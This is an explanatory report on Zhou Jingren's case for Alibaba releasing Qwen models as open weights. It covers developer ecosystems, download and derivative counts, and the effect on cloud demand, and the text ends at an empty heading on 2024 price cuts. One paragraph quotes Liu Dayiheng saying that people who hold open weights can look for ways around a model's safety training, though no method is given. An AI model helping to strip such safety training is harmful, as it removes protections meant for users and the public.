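# Zhou Jingren's case for open models: developer ecosystems and cloud demand

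## Zhou Jingren, the Qwen models and Alibaba Cloud's business

Zhou Jingren is a computer scientist who built up Qwen, the Chinese technology company Alibaba's family of AI models, and ran it until June 2026. The core of Qwen is a series of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text themselves. People use them to answer questions, write code or carry out longer tasks. Alibaba launched Qwen in April 2023 under the Chinese name Tongyi Qianwen. Since August of that year it has let anyone download many of the models for free, while its computing division, Alibaba Cloud, sells servers and access to models. In interviews and speeches between 2022 and early 2026, Zhou argued that free models attract developers whose work improves the technology and make it cheaper for businesses to try AI, and that giving models away suits a company whose business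 is the cloud.

### Career and the 2026 reorganisation

Zhou holds a master's degree (2001) and a doctorate (2004) from Columbia University, according to *What We Miss When We Talk About AI* (Young, 2025), an account of a lecture Zhou gave there. He worked on databases and large-scale data processing at Microsoft before he moved to Alibaba. *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, Pandaily's English version of a long interview with the Chinese business outlet LatePost, dates the move to 2015. *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？* (林, 2026), a report in the Southern Metropolis Daily, dates it to 2016, when Zhou became chief scientist of Alibaba Cloud. Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026) also gives 2016, but in a timeline that Caixin labels as AI-generated, so it is weak support. Zhou may have moved in late 2015 and formally taken the post in 2016, but that is a guess.

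His early work at Alibaba was on search, product recommendation and advertising for its shopping sites, and he led the research institute that came before DAMO Academy, the company's main research arm. In late 2022 he became chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab, the group that develops Qwen. He held both posts for more than three years, and LatePost described him in April 2025 as the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models. He therefore had the main say in which models Alibaba gave away and was also responsible for the technology of its cloud business, which sells computing. When LatePost asked which of the two had priority, Zhou said they ranked equally, "because the two cannot be separated". In late 2025 he joined the Alibaba Partnership, the small group of executives that steers the company.

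Then Alibaba reorganised its AI work three times in three months. On 16 March 2026 it gathered its model, cloud-model and AI application teams into a group called Alibaba Token Hub, under the chief executive, Eddie Wu Yongming. On 8 April it turned Tongyi Lab into a full business unit. Zhou stayed in charge of that unit and became chief AI architect on a new technology committee, but gave up the post of chief technology officer at Alibaba Cloud. On 8 June Alibaba merged his unit with Future Life Lab, a team from its shopping business that had made a video-generation model, to form a new division, Token Foundry. Wu leads the division himself (Chen, 2026, *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*). Zhou became chief scientist of the whole company and went to found the Alibaba AI Future Research Institute, which will do frontier research.

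Sources disagree on whether this was a promotion. 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026), a news item from the day of the change, presented the new title as the highest scientific rank at Alibaba and as recognition of his work. *周靖人走下主舞台*, a September commentary by 正见TrueView (2026), argued that his titles had grown while his control over operations shrank. Alibaba denied on 14 June that he had resigned. The reporting lines support the commentary on who runs Qwen, since the team that trains the models no longer reports to him. In September Alibaba put Liu Dayiheng, a senior researcher on the team, in charge of the Qwen language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Zhou was making the decisions when he gave his statements up to January 2026, but those statements don't show what Wu and Liu will choose to release.

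### Open weights, closed models and open-source software

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's output is good. Qwen-7B, the first Qwen model that Alibaba released, has about seven billion of them. Anyone with the file of weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has a working model. An open-weight model is one whose owner publishes that file. The owner of a closed model keeps it on its own servers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their leading models. DW (2026) made the same distinction in a report on Chinese developers.

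A customer of a closed model sends requests over the internet and receives the output. The customer cannot copy the model or run it elsewhere, and can retrain it only as far as the owner offers that as a service. The owner can change the model, raise the price or withdraw it. Someone who has downloaded open weights can run the model on any machine with enough memory and keep the same version for years. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) and share the derivative model, within the terms of the licence. At a panel in Wuzhen in November 2026, covered in 光明网's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026), Liu cited two practical benefits: a company can keep sensitive data on its own premises, and the model works without a network connection.

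贾 (2026), in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*, a report in China Youth Daily, quoted Liu as saying on the same occasion that open models do carry some extra safety problems. He explained that Alibaba cannot recall a model once copies have spread, or fix it remotely as the owner of a closed model can, and that people who hold the weights can look for ways around its safety training.

Zhou and Alibaba call all of this "open source", a term from software. Programmers who open-source a program publish its source code, the human-readable text from which a computer builds the program, so that others can read it, correct it and rebuild the program. Weights offer much less of this. Nobody can read billions of numbers line by line, and the makers of open-weight models usually don't release the training data, so people who download a model can alter it but can't retrace how it was made or retrain it from scratch. *Alibaba's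 Open-Source AI Journey* (2025), an article on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, lists the chance to inspect training data among the benefits of open source. Yet it mentions only code, weights and documentation as coming with Qwen-7B. This loose use of the term matters because Zhou's favourite precedents, the data-processing programs Spark and Flink and the phone system Android, are open source in the original software sense.

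Alibaba releases Qwen in many sizes because a model's size determines what hardware a user needs. Qwen3, released in April 2025, came in eight open versions, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Zhou told LatePost that the 4-billion version suits phones and the 8-billion version suits personal computers and cars, while companies favour the 32-billion version. The 30-billion and 235-billion versions use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token (a small piece of text, and the industry's unit for measuring model use). The 235-billion version activates 22 billion parameters at a time. By November 2026, Liu put the number of open Qwen models at more than 470. Alibaba has kept some others closed, including models in the Max line.

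### What Alibaba Cloud sells

Zhou describes the cloud business as having three levels. At the lowest, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a customer rents processors, storage and network connections, and installs and runs everything else. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds systems for handling data and training machine-learning models, which Alibaba maintains so that customers need not build their own. At the top level, Model as a Service (MaaS), the customer uses a finished model without managing the systems beneath it. Zhou told LatePost that he places models at the top because a model fuses data and computation into a "higher-order product" than either.

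He dates the idea to the autumn of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. At first he used the term MaaS more broadly than the industry does now, when it normally means selling the use of a model by the token. In Alizila's *Q&A*, an edited interview from about November 2023, Zhou called ModelScope an example of MaaS, though it is a platform for sharing models that developers can download for free. Alibaba opened it in November 2022 with nearly 400 models that DAMO Academy had developed over five years. It also hosts models from other makers and tools for testing models online, fine-tuning them and deploying them.

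The paid counterpart is Bailian, which Alibaba launched in June 2023 and calls Model Studio in English. Developers use it to call models over the internet and build applications on them. It has always offered other companies' models alongside Qwen. Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud’s Model Studio Tops 200,000 Registrations* (2024) mentions models from Baichuan, a Chinese rival. Zhou told LatePost that a complete MaaS offering has to carry several makers' models and let customers choose, and that Alibaba Cloud had supported models from DeepSeek, another rival, from the beginning. In his account, customers pay largely for the service around the model. A cloud provider has to absorb sudden peaks in demand and guarantee response times, and it cannot turn customers away when it is busy.

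To see how these products fit together, suppose a furniture retailer wants a model to draft replies to 40,000 customer emails a month.

A retailer can download a Qwen model and run it on its own machines. It buys a server with suitable graphics processors and employs someone to maintain it. The emails the model processes stay on that server, and Alibaba earns nothing from this use.

The retailer can put the same downloaded file on servers rented from Alibaba Cloud. Its engineers still install and update the model, but the retailer no longer owns the hardware. It pays Alibaba for the servers, at the IaaS level, but not for the model. The retailer could instead rent from a competitor. In the 2023 interview, Zhou listed other companies' clouds among the places where developers could run models from ModelScope.

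The retailer could also skip the download and use Bailian. Its software would send each email to Alibaba, which runs the model, returns a draft and bills by the token. If an email with its instructions and order history comes to 1,500 tokens and the reply to 300, the month's work is 60 million tokens in and 12 million out. DW gave prices of $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for V4-Flash, a cheap DeepSeek model. At those rates the retailer would pay about $12. Qwen prices vary by model and may be several times higher, but a small user would still pay much less than the cost of its own server. Of these routes, only Bailian gives the retailer access to closed Qwen models.

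Token counts show outsiders how much Qwen is used through Bailian, but they leave out companies that run Qwen themselves, even on Alibaba's servers. 李 (2025), in *阿里云AI大模型“狂飙*, a report from Alibaba Cloud's 2025 conference, described a large number of firms running Qwen themselves on those servers.

### Where Zhou made his case

Most of what Zhou has said about open models comes from occasions that promoted Alibaba's products. The Apsara Conference is Alibaba Cloud's annual event, and Alibaba Cloud (2024) used it to announce its Qwen2.5 models. Alizila edited and published the 2023 interview. Zhou also spoke at the World AI Conference, an industry gathering in Shanghai, and on a state television programme. Longport's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024) reported his conference remarks, and Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* summarised the programme in English. The LatePost interview is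 the strongest evidence of his reasoning because it lasted three hours and the interviewers pressed him on whether open models might lead Alibaba to lose paying customers.

| Date | Occasion | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Launch of ModelScope | Alibaba opens its model-sharing platform | Pandaily |
| August 2023 | Release of Qwen-7B | Alibaba publishes the weights of a Qwen model for the first time | Alizila |
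| December 2023 | Release of Qwen-72B | Alibaba adds a far larger open model, and a small one with 1.8 billion parameters | Alizila |
| 5 July 2024 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Zhou restates Alibaba Cloud's commitment to open source | Longport |
| 19 September 2024 | Apsara Conference, Hangzhou | Alibaba Cloud releases more than 100 open Qwen2.5 models | Alibaba Cloud |
| 29 April 2025 | LatePost interview | LatePost publishes its long interview with Zhou, recorded earlier, on the day Qwen3 appears | Pandaily |
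| 24 September 2025 | Apsara Conference, Hangzhou | Alibaba Cloud presents seven models, and Zhou talks to reporters about MaaS | 李 |
| 25 January 2026 | CCTV Finance, *Dialogue* | Zhou joins a panel on why Chinese models are becoming a global foundation for AI | Geopolitechs |

Since becoming chief scientist, Zhou has spoken publicly about subjects other than open models. In *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale*, an abstract for a database conference, Zhou (2026) discusses the engineering of training and running large models; only the attached biography mentions that Qwen is open. On a panel at the Bund conference in Shanghai in September 2026, he talked about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, and argued that understanding what the user wants is a job for the whole system, not just the model, as 节点AI (2026) reported in *从外滩大会看 AI 新经济*.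 He was not on the programme of that month's Apsara Conference, where he had presented Alibaba's main AI releases in earlier years. At Wuzhen in November, Liu, rather than Zhou, made Alibaba's case for open models.

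## The argument that open models attract developers and improve through their feedback

Zhou never set out this argument from start to finish. He gave parts of it to LatePost in April 2025 and other parts on CCTV in January 2026. Put in order, with his words as Pandaily and Geopolitechs translated them, they come to four premises:

1. Few firms can afford to train advanced models, so the technology could end up with a handful of giants unless someone releases it. "Only a small number of companies can afford that scale of resources," Zhou said in January 2026.
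2. Free weights let companies and researchers experiment at little risk. Because the models cost nothing, Zhou said in April 2025, "enterprises can try business integration without hesitation".
3. More users means more contributors. In January 2026 Zhou said that open release allows "far more developers to contribute their ideas and creativity".
4. Their contributions make the technology better. In April 2025 Zhou said that developers' innovations and companies' feedback would "promote technological evolution".

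The worry about concentration gives the public a reason to want open models, but only the claim about feedback gives Alibaba a technical reason to release them. Without feedback, Alibaba would pay for the training while only other people's products improved. Zhou came to that claim gradually. When Alibaba released Qwen-7B in August 2023, he spoke of letting more developers "reap the benefits of generative AI", TechNode reported. By December, in an Alibaba Cloud announcement, he was calling an open-source ecosystem "critical" to the development of language models and applications.

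### Who can train a model and who can try one

Zhou is right that few organisations train very large open models from scratch. The US company Hugging Face runs the Hub, the main website where developers share open models. Most of the models above 100 billion parameters that US organisations released there in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). Open release also seems to have helped more companies build models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) described how Chinese app companies such as Xiaohongshu and Meituan began to train their own models once strong open ones made it practical.

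But releasing a model's weights spreads its use more than control over how it is made. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues that when developers publish neither data nor code, their design decisions become everyone else's defaults. If a Qwen model handles Swahili badly, every derivative inherits that weakness, and each user has to train it away separately. The effect is large because use is concentrated in so few models. By August 2026, 1.5 per cent of the Hub's model repositories (the folders that hold each model's files) accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads.

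The evidence that open models make experimentation cheap is better, at least among researchers. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reported that at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one. Companies still have to pay for hardware and staff, but they can find out whether an open model suits them before signing a contract.

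Some guests who joined Zhou on CCTV explained why they chose Alibaba's models. Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot vacuum maker Ecovacs, said that openness lets his company adapt Qwen and to some extent run it on its own premises. He also said that Chinese models offer better value per token than foreign ones, though a cheap closed model could offer the same advantage. Wang Qian's company, Invariant Robot, builds models for controlling robots and takes their language ability and part of their vision from open models, with Qwen as its first choice. Wang said that his team could not integrate a closed model deeply enough to do this. Xiong Yihui, who makes software for producing short dramas, said that Alibaba's open video model, Wanxiang, could be fine-tuned to get details such as acting style right.

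All of the founders were sharing a panel with two Alibaba executives, and Alibaba Cloud published excerpts two days later, so they were unlikely to complain. Wang's reason is still sound, because anyone building a model on top of another needs its weights. But the founders explained what their companies get from Alibaba's models, not what Alibaba gets in return.

### Making a release usable

Zhou told LatePost that publishing weights is only the start, and that Alibaba chooses which model sizes to release based on what different developers can afford and what they need the model to do. Wanxiang, for example, came in a version small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

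Qwen3 comes in a range of sizes mostly because devices differ in how much memory they have. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a billion parameters take up about 2 gigabytes, so the weights alone of the 4-billion version for phones need about 8 gigabytes, which is too much for many phones. Quantization, which stores each number less precisely, reduces this to about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits, with some loss of quality. It also shrinks the 8-billion version from 16 gigabytes to 4, and the 32-billion version from 64 to 16, which is small enough for a single good graphics card. The 235-billion model takes about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits and needs a server. Alibaba does some of the quantizing itself. According to Alibaba Cloud, the 2024 release of Qwen2.5 included versions quantized to several levels of precision, as well as base models for people who want to do their own training.

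Developers also need a program that loads the weights and handles requests efficiently. vLLM and SGLang are two popular open ones, but a model with a new design won't run on them until someone writes the code for it. Zhou said that Qwen3 worked with both from the start, so developers could try it right away. Qwen3 also supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools.

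Some of Alibaba's rivals release much less for people with small machines. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same summer report. The summary attributes Qwen's popularity as a base for other models to regular releases, a full range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Alibaba's first licence was tighter and let companies use Qwen-7B freely only if they had fewer than 100 million monthly users.

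### What the download and derivative counts measure

Zhou treats developers' choices as the first test of whether the ecosystem works and cites downloads and derivative models as evidence. The August 2026 totals come from China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

| Date | Total downloads | Derivative models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | over 1.5 million | not given | Alibaba Cloud |
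| September 2024 | over 40 million | over 50,000 on the Hub | Alibaba Cloud |
| October 2024 | not given | over 80,000 | Pandaily |
| April 2025 | 300 million | over 100,000 | Pandaily |
| January 2026 | over 700 million | about 180,000 | Geopolitechs |
| August 2026 | over 3 billion | over 300,000; 151,448 on the Hub | China Daily |
| December 2026 | not given | over 170,000 on the Hub | 凤凰网 |

Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, attributed all 3 billion downloads to the previous six months, while China Daily gave 3 billion as the total since the first release. China Daily's account fits the other figures better. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on the Hub in 2026. Adding the 700 million that the CCTV host cited in January gives about 2.75 billion, and downloads from ModelScope and other sites could make up the rest.

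The derivative totals do not form a single series. Constellation Research quoted Hugging Face's finding that developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Counting back from 151,448 at that rate gives about 110,000 on the Hub in January, when Zhou said 180,000. He may have included other platforms or used a looser definition. The definition makes a large difference. By mid-2025, Hugging Face counted over 113,000 models built on Qwen, but over 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag. On the Hub's stricter count, developers have added roughly 170 derivatives a day since August, which is steady but much slower growth than the company's totals suggest.

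A download is a request for a model's files, often made by software rather than a person. A company can add thousands of downloads if its servers fetch the model every time they start, while another can download it once and serve a million customers from its own copies. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which helps search programs compare texts, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, three-quarters as many as the whole Qwen family, but only 5,156 likes from users. Automated systems probably made most of those downloads.

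Derivatives take more effort, though sometimes not much. The AI Wire reported 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The Qwen team published only 54 of them, and volunteers did the rest. Their work brings Qwen to machines that Alibaba would otherwise have had to support itself, but converting a model doesn't make it more capable. Some uploads are also automated now. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub.

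Outside researchers have studied the Hub's records. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and covered 851,000 models, which accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also relies mainly on Hub data to track downloads and fine-tuned versions. Researchers can use this data to check Hugging Face's figures but not Alibaba's totals for all platforms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, lists what the Hub records about each one, including its name, likes, downloads, task and creation date. None of those fields shows whether a fine-tuned model was ever used in a product. The Hub also misses models that companies keep private, and Zhou made the same point when he told LatePost that the true number of derivatives was higher than the count. The figures are good evidence that a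 great many people build on Qwen, but they don't show how many depend on it.

### The reported move to DeepSeek

Developers can drop an open model as easily as they adopt it. LatePost asked Zhou about reports that more than 20 per cent of developers using Qwen had switched to DeepSeek after it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The interviewers did not say who had measured this or how. Zhou replied that Alibaba had seen no significant migration. He said it was normal for developers to try different models, since an open community "inherently cannot be exclusive".

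Later counts support Zhou's argument. Hugging Face found about 6,000 derivatives of DeepSeek's models, compared with 113,000 of Qwen's. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a newsletter article from early 2026, also put Qwen far ahead on adoption, "with a little help from DeepSeek". But derivative counts would miss much of any shift to R1. The full model has 671 billion parameters, too many for most developers to fine-tune, so they would be more likely to use it through a paid service. DeepSeek also built some of its smaller R1 models on Qwen, so a developer who switched to one of those was still running a Qwen derivative.

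Zhou added that developers would come over as long as Qwen kept improving. That is plausible, but it reverses the ecosystem argument, in which developers' work improves the model. Both can be true. Download and derivative counts cannot show whether developers' work improves Qwen, because the counts would rise even if Alibaba's own researchers did all the improving.

### How outside work can reach the next model

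Ordinary open-source software has a clear process for turning feedback into improvements. A programmer who finds a fault in Spark, one of Zhou's favourite precedents, writes a correction, called a patch, and sends it to Spark's maintainers. If they accept the patch, they merge it into the shared code, and everyone who installs the next version gets the fix.

Improvements from fine-tuning an open model can't be copied directly into its next generation. Suppose a hospital trains the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on its own discharge letters. The training may slightly change billions of numbers, and nobody can isolate the changes responsible for the improvement and transfer them to the next Qwen, which may have a different number of parameters in a different arrangement. LatePost's editors noted that each upgrade means redoing the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general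 data. Engineers can sometimes average several fine-tuned versions of the same model, but that does not carry the hospital's gains into a newly trained one. Alibaba learns nothing from the hospital's work unless the hospital shares its data or explains its method.

The comparison with Spark does hold for the software around the model. When someone makes vLLM faster, Qwen runs faster too. Outsiders also report faults and publish training methods that the Qwen team can copy. Pandaily mentions that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's team used Qwen to train a reasoning model very cheaply. DeepSeek and Baidu can read such research too. Alibaba's only advantage is that the experiments used its model, so the results are more likely to work on the next Qwen without much adjustment.

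Owners of closed models also get feedback, some of it automatically, because every request passes through their servers and they can study what goes wrong where their terms allow it. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba nothing unless it chooses to. Zhou told LatePost that Alibaba's own products, such as its Quark app, give his team feedback. Those products could do so even if every Qwen model were closed, so his argument requires open release to bring in enough extra help to make up for the use that Alibaba can't see. Lin Junyang, who ran Qwen's open-source work, said in 2024 that the community had "given us a lot of feedback". Cao reported the remark in *Alibaba strengthens commitment to open-source development of AI models*, an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, but quoted no example.

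Users influenced at least one change to Qwen3. The models Alibaba released in April 2025 were hybrids that could either answer at once or reason step by step first, and developers could cap the number of tokens used for reasoning. Zhou told LatePost that hybrids would be an important trend. In July the Qwen team abandoned the design, announcing on X that, after talking with the community, it would train separate models for direct answers and for reasoning to get the best quality from each.

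This is the kind of feedback Zhou described, and Alibaba acted on it within three months. But the team did not say whose comments had influenced the decision, or how far its own tests had supported the same conclusion. It already knew the drawbacks of a hybrid model, which Zhou had said in April was far harder to train than a pure reasoning model because it must learn two different patterns of output. Open weights may have helped, since anyone could test both modes on their own machine and publish the results. However, paying users of a closed model could have made the same complaint, and no outsider's weights went into the new models.

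### Robin Li's objections and Baidu's change of course

Robin Li Yanhong, co-founder and chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, rejected open release in early 2024. Cao reported that Li thought it would not be cost-effective for Ernie, Baidu's language model, and that the market already had too many open models. In November 2023 Li had called the repeated launches of new Chinese models "a huge waste of resources".

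Li's point about cost applies most strongly to the weakest part of Zhou's argument. A company that releases its weights pays for all the training and gets mostly advice in return, while a software company that opens its code can get finished work from outside developers. Li was also right that the field was crowded. By August 2026, 85.6 per cent of the models on the Hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, though Qwen was among the few that attracted users. Crowding is a good reason not to release a model that would go unnoticed, but it should not deter a company that can expect to be near the top.

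Baidu itself later began releasing models openly, including the Ernie 4.5 series. Hugging Face linked the change to new investment in PaddlePaddle, Baidu's software for building AI models, and in Kunlunxin, its chip business. It argued that Baidu could cut costs, attract developers and influence technical standards by connecting its models, software and chips in a more open system. It did not list better models through outside feedback among the gains. Baidu's reversal therefore supports the case for open models as a way to win users for a company's other products, but offers little support for Zhou's claim that those users improve the models.

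## The argument that open models increase demand for cloud services

Alibaba can gain from giving a model away even if outsiders never improve it, provided that enough of the model's users buy computing from Alibaba Cloud. The argument is that a free model leads more companies to try AI, and some of their trials become working applications, which need computing every time someone uses them. Alibaba Cloud sells part of that computing. Zhou himself argued that free models increase demand for computing in this way, but the clearest statements that Alibaba earns money from that demand come from his colleagues.

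### What Zhou, Lin and Tsai said

Zhou came closest to making the whole argument on CCTV in January 2026. In Geopolitechs' translation, he said that the use of models is "tightly linked to cloud computing", because making them available at any time and place requires a stable platform that can scale with demand. He added that Alibaba Cloud wanted to be the most open AI cloud in China and therefore cared a great deal about releasing its models. Later in the programme, he said that open models speed up adoption by making it easier for companies to experiment. He did not say that Alibaba Cloud would win the resulting business, or that it released models for that purpose.

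He left the same gap when he told LatePost that models and the cloud could not be separated. He said a weak model makes a cloud's AI services less attractive, while a strong model on a poor cloud costs too much to run. Customers, in Pandaily's translation, want "strong model + low cost + high elasticity", where elasticity is the ability to add computing quickly and give it up again. That is a good reason for one company to own both a model and a cloud, but it applies equally to closed models. Google, for example, sells its closed models through its own cloud.

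In July 2025 Zhou described computing as leading to adoption, rather than adoption leading to demand for computing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) quoted him as saying that Alibaba was investing in infrastructure "to foster the widespread adoption of generative AI technologies". Both can be true, since cheap computing encourages use and more use justifies building more infrastructure, but only the effect of use on demand gives Alibaba a commercial reason to release weights.

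Lin Junyang of the Qwen team wrote in 2024 that open release had helped Alibaba sell its models because the developers who used them were "mainly the core engineers at our potential customers", as Cao reported. An engineer who has spent a month testing Qwen knows what it does well and may recommend Alibaba when their employer needs a supplier. Lin's argument would hold even if the engineer tested Qwen on a laptop and Alibaba earned nothing from the test. Lin did not say how many of these engineers' employers became customers.

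Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, made the case most directly, at a summit in Dubai in early 2026. According to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he said that companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from open ones, while "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google can earn it elsewhere, for instance by selling computing. Tsai said Alibaba was already making money because people were "training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure" (inference means running a finished model). "Their models" could include Qwen derivatives, but also models unrelated to Qwen.

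Aishi Technology, the company of Wang Changhu, a guest on the CCTV programme, developed its own video-generation model and uses Alibaba Cloud for infrastructure, model services and international deployment. It would need a cloud provider even if Alibaba had not released any weights.

### Complements and the break-even point

Economists call two products complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheap printers, for example, increase sales of ink. A company that sells one product may therefore benefit from making the other cheap or free. At VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, Tsai said that open release would "proliferate applications". ARPU's *Why Alibaba Is Giving Away Its Advanced AI Models for Free*, a newsletter article, argued that more applications need more computing, and compared Alibaba to a company that gives away razors to sell blades.

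A razor maker can design a razor that takes only its own blades, but Qwen runs on any suitable server, and Alibaba has worked to keep it that way by supporting the main open programs for running models. Alibaba is more like an electricity company that gives away heaters, which raise total demand for electricity but benefit the company only when households buy their electricity from it. Zhou's own description of the cloud as the "water, electricity, and fuel" of AI fits this comparison better.

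An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on that share. Suppose that a closed model would bring Alibaba 1,000 customers, each yielding 100 after the cost of serving them. Alibaba would make 100,000. If it releases the model instead, 10,000 companies adopt it. Those that use Alibaba Cloud yield only 60 each, because rivals can offer the same model and Alibaba has to keep its prices down. The cost of training is the same either way, so it drops out. If *s* is the share of adopters that use Alibaba Cloud, opening the model pays when

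10,000 × *s* × 60 > 1,000 × 100,

which means that *s* must be more than one-sixth, or about 16.7 per cent. Alibaba can lose five adopters out of six to other suppliers and still break even. The threshold moves a good deal if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Adopters | Yield per Alibaba Cloud user | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 10,000 | 60 | 16.7% |
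| The model is less popular | 5,000 | 60 | 33.3% |
| Rivals force prices down further | 10,000 | 40 | 25% |
| Users also buy storage and databases | 10,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Few companies want the model | 1,500 | 60 | Cannot break even |

The last row shows the situation Robin Li feared for Baidu. Alibaba would have so few adopters that it would lose money even if all of them used its cloud. The row above it matches a hope Longport described in 2024, that customers' spending would snowball as they moved more of their business to the cloud.

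The illustration also overstates the benefit of open release because it counts every adopter on Alibaba Cloud as a gain. Some would have rented servers from Alibaba anyway to run another company's model. If 500 companies would have done so, at the same yield of 60, keeping Qwen closed would bring in 130,000 rather than 100,000, and the threshold would rise to 21.7 per cent.

Nobody outside Alibaba knows the real values. The nearest public figure is the research firm Omdia's estimate that Alibaba Cloud had 35.8 per cent of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, cited in KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). That figure isn't directly comparable with the threshold, because many adopters don't rent from a cloud and many are outside China. If half of all adopters ran Qwen on their own machines and the rest chose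 clouds in line with Omdia's figure, about 17.9 per cent of adopters would rent from Alibaba, barely enough to break even in the original illustration.

### Running Qwen on other companies' computers

The main objection to this argument is that other suppliers can collect the revenue. Zhang Liang, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud, said on CCTV that customers who can manage their own computing could use the company's PAI platform to rent processing power and deploy open models. But the licence doesn't require them to use PAI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, added Qwen3 models to its Bedrock service in September 2025.

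Tiezhen Wang, who used to head Hugging Face's work in the Asia-Pacific region, said in AI Proem's podcast *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping* that the creators of open models may not earn money from them, while the companies that run the models for customers and the makers of the chips they use do. He compared this with open-source databases, which cloud providers have long sold as services without paying the original developers. Some Chinese model makers have responded by tightening their licences. Wang also thought that Alibaba had benefited indirectly from Qwen, because it has become the default model for researchers, which makes it easy for Alibaba to approach them about other business.

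Figures on where people run Qwen are patchy, because companies that use their own machines need not report their use and cloud providers see only their own customers' use. Partial data comes from Databricks, a US company that sells a data and AI platform. In its figures for early November 2026, the GLM models of Zhipu, a Chinese rival, accounted for more than 60 per cent of token use among open-weight models, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Qwen and all the others shared the remainder, so Qwen's huge lead in downloads does not translate into a lead in paid use everywhere.

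Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot vacuum maker Ecovacs, appeared with Zhou and said that his company had spent about 1 million yuan on calls to large models in three months and could spend 10 million yuan in 2026. That increase, to two and a half times the earlier rate, would fit Zhou's argument. But Qian also praised Qwen because Ecovacs could run it partly on its own premises, where further growth in use would bring Alibaba no payment for calls. He called Qwen the model his company relied on most, but did not say how much of the money went to Alibaba.

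Zhou's first answer to the objection is that a business needs more than a working copy of a model. When LatePost asked whether DeepSeek, which had carefully tuned its own cluster of processors, might become a cloud provider, he said that it had computing power, infrastructure and models, but not a complete cloud service, which also needs elasticity and service-level agreements (contractual promises about matters like response time and reliability). Some customers need each answer quickly, while others want to process large volumes as cheaply as possible.

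LatePost also asked Zhou about DeepSeek's calculation that its paid service could make a profit of 545 per cent of its costs, a gross margin of about 85 per cent. He praised the engineering but called the calculation "idealized", because a real cloud provider also has to serve all its customers properly at busy times.

His point about elasticity is strong for a company with uneven demand. Suppose an online shop needs ten servers for two hours a day and one server for the other 22. It would pay for 240 server-hours a day if it bought ten servers, but only 42 if it rented what it needed. Renting would be cheaper even at five times the hourly cost of owning. A factory that runs the same model at a steady rate all day would not save money this way and might prefer its own machines.

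Elasticity might lead an adopter to move from its own servers to the cloud, but it isn't a reason to choose Alibaba's cloud over others. Zhou named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as Alibaba's international competitors, and all three can offer elasticity too. He also acknowledged that Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had developed rapidly.

The second answer is that a cloud company should offer every good model and let customers choose, as Alibaba did by offering DeepSeek's models. Alibaba can then still sell computing to developers who lose interest in Qwen. But this also weakens Zhou's case for releasing Qwen, because a cloud company benefits more from good open models when somebody else pays to train them. If Alibaba can earn money from DeepSeek's free models, Amazon can do the same with Qwen.

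Zhou's remarks suggest a possible solution, though he did not present it as one. He told LatePost that engineers now have to consider the cost of running a model while training it, and he said on CCTV that Alibaba could improve its models and cloud systems together. If that makes Qwen cheaper to run on Alibaba's servers than on anyone else's, Alibaba gains more than its rivals from each new user. He offered no cost comparison. Alibaba's chips could increase any such advantage. Global Times reported in November 2026 that the company was training the next generation of Qwen on them. Work on the open-source software that runs Qwen tends to reduce the advantage, because it makes the model efficient on everyone's servers.

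### The 2024 price cuts

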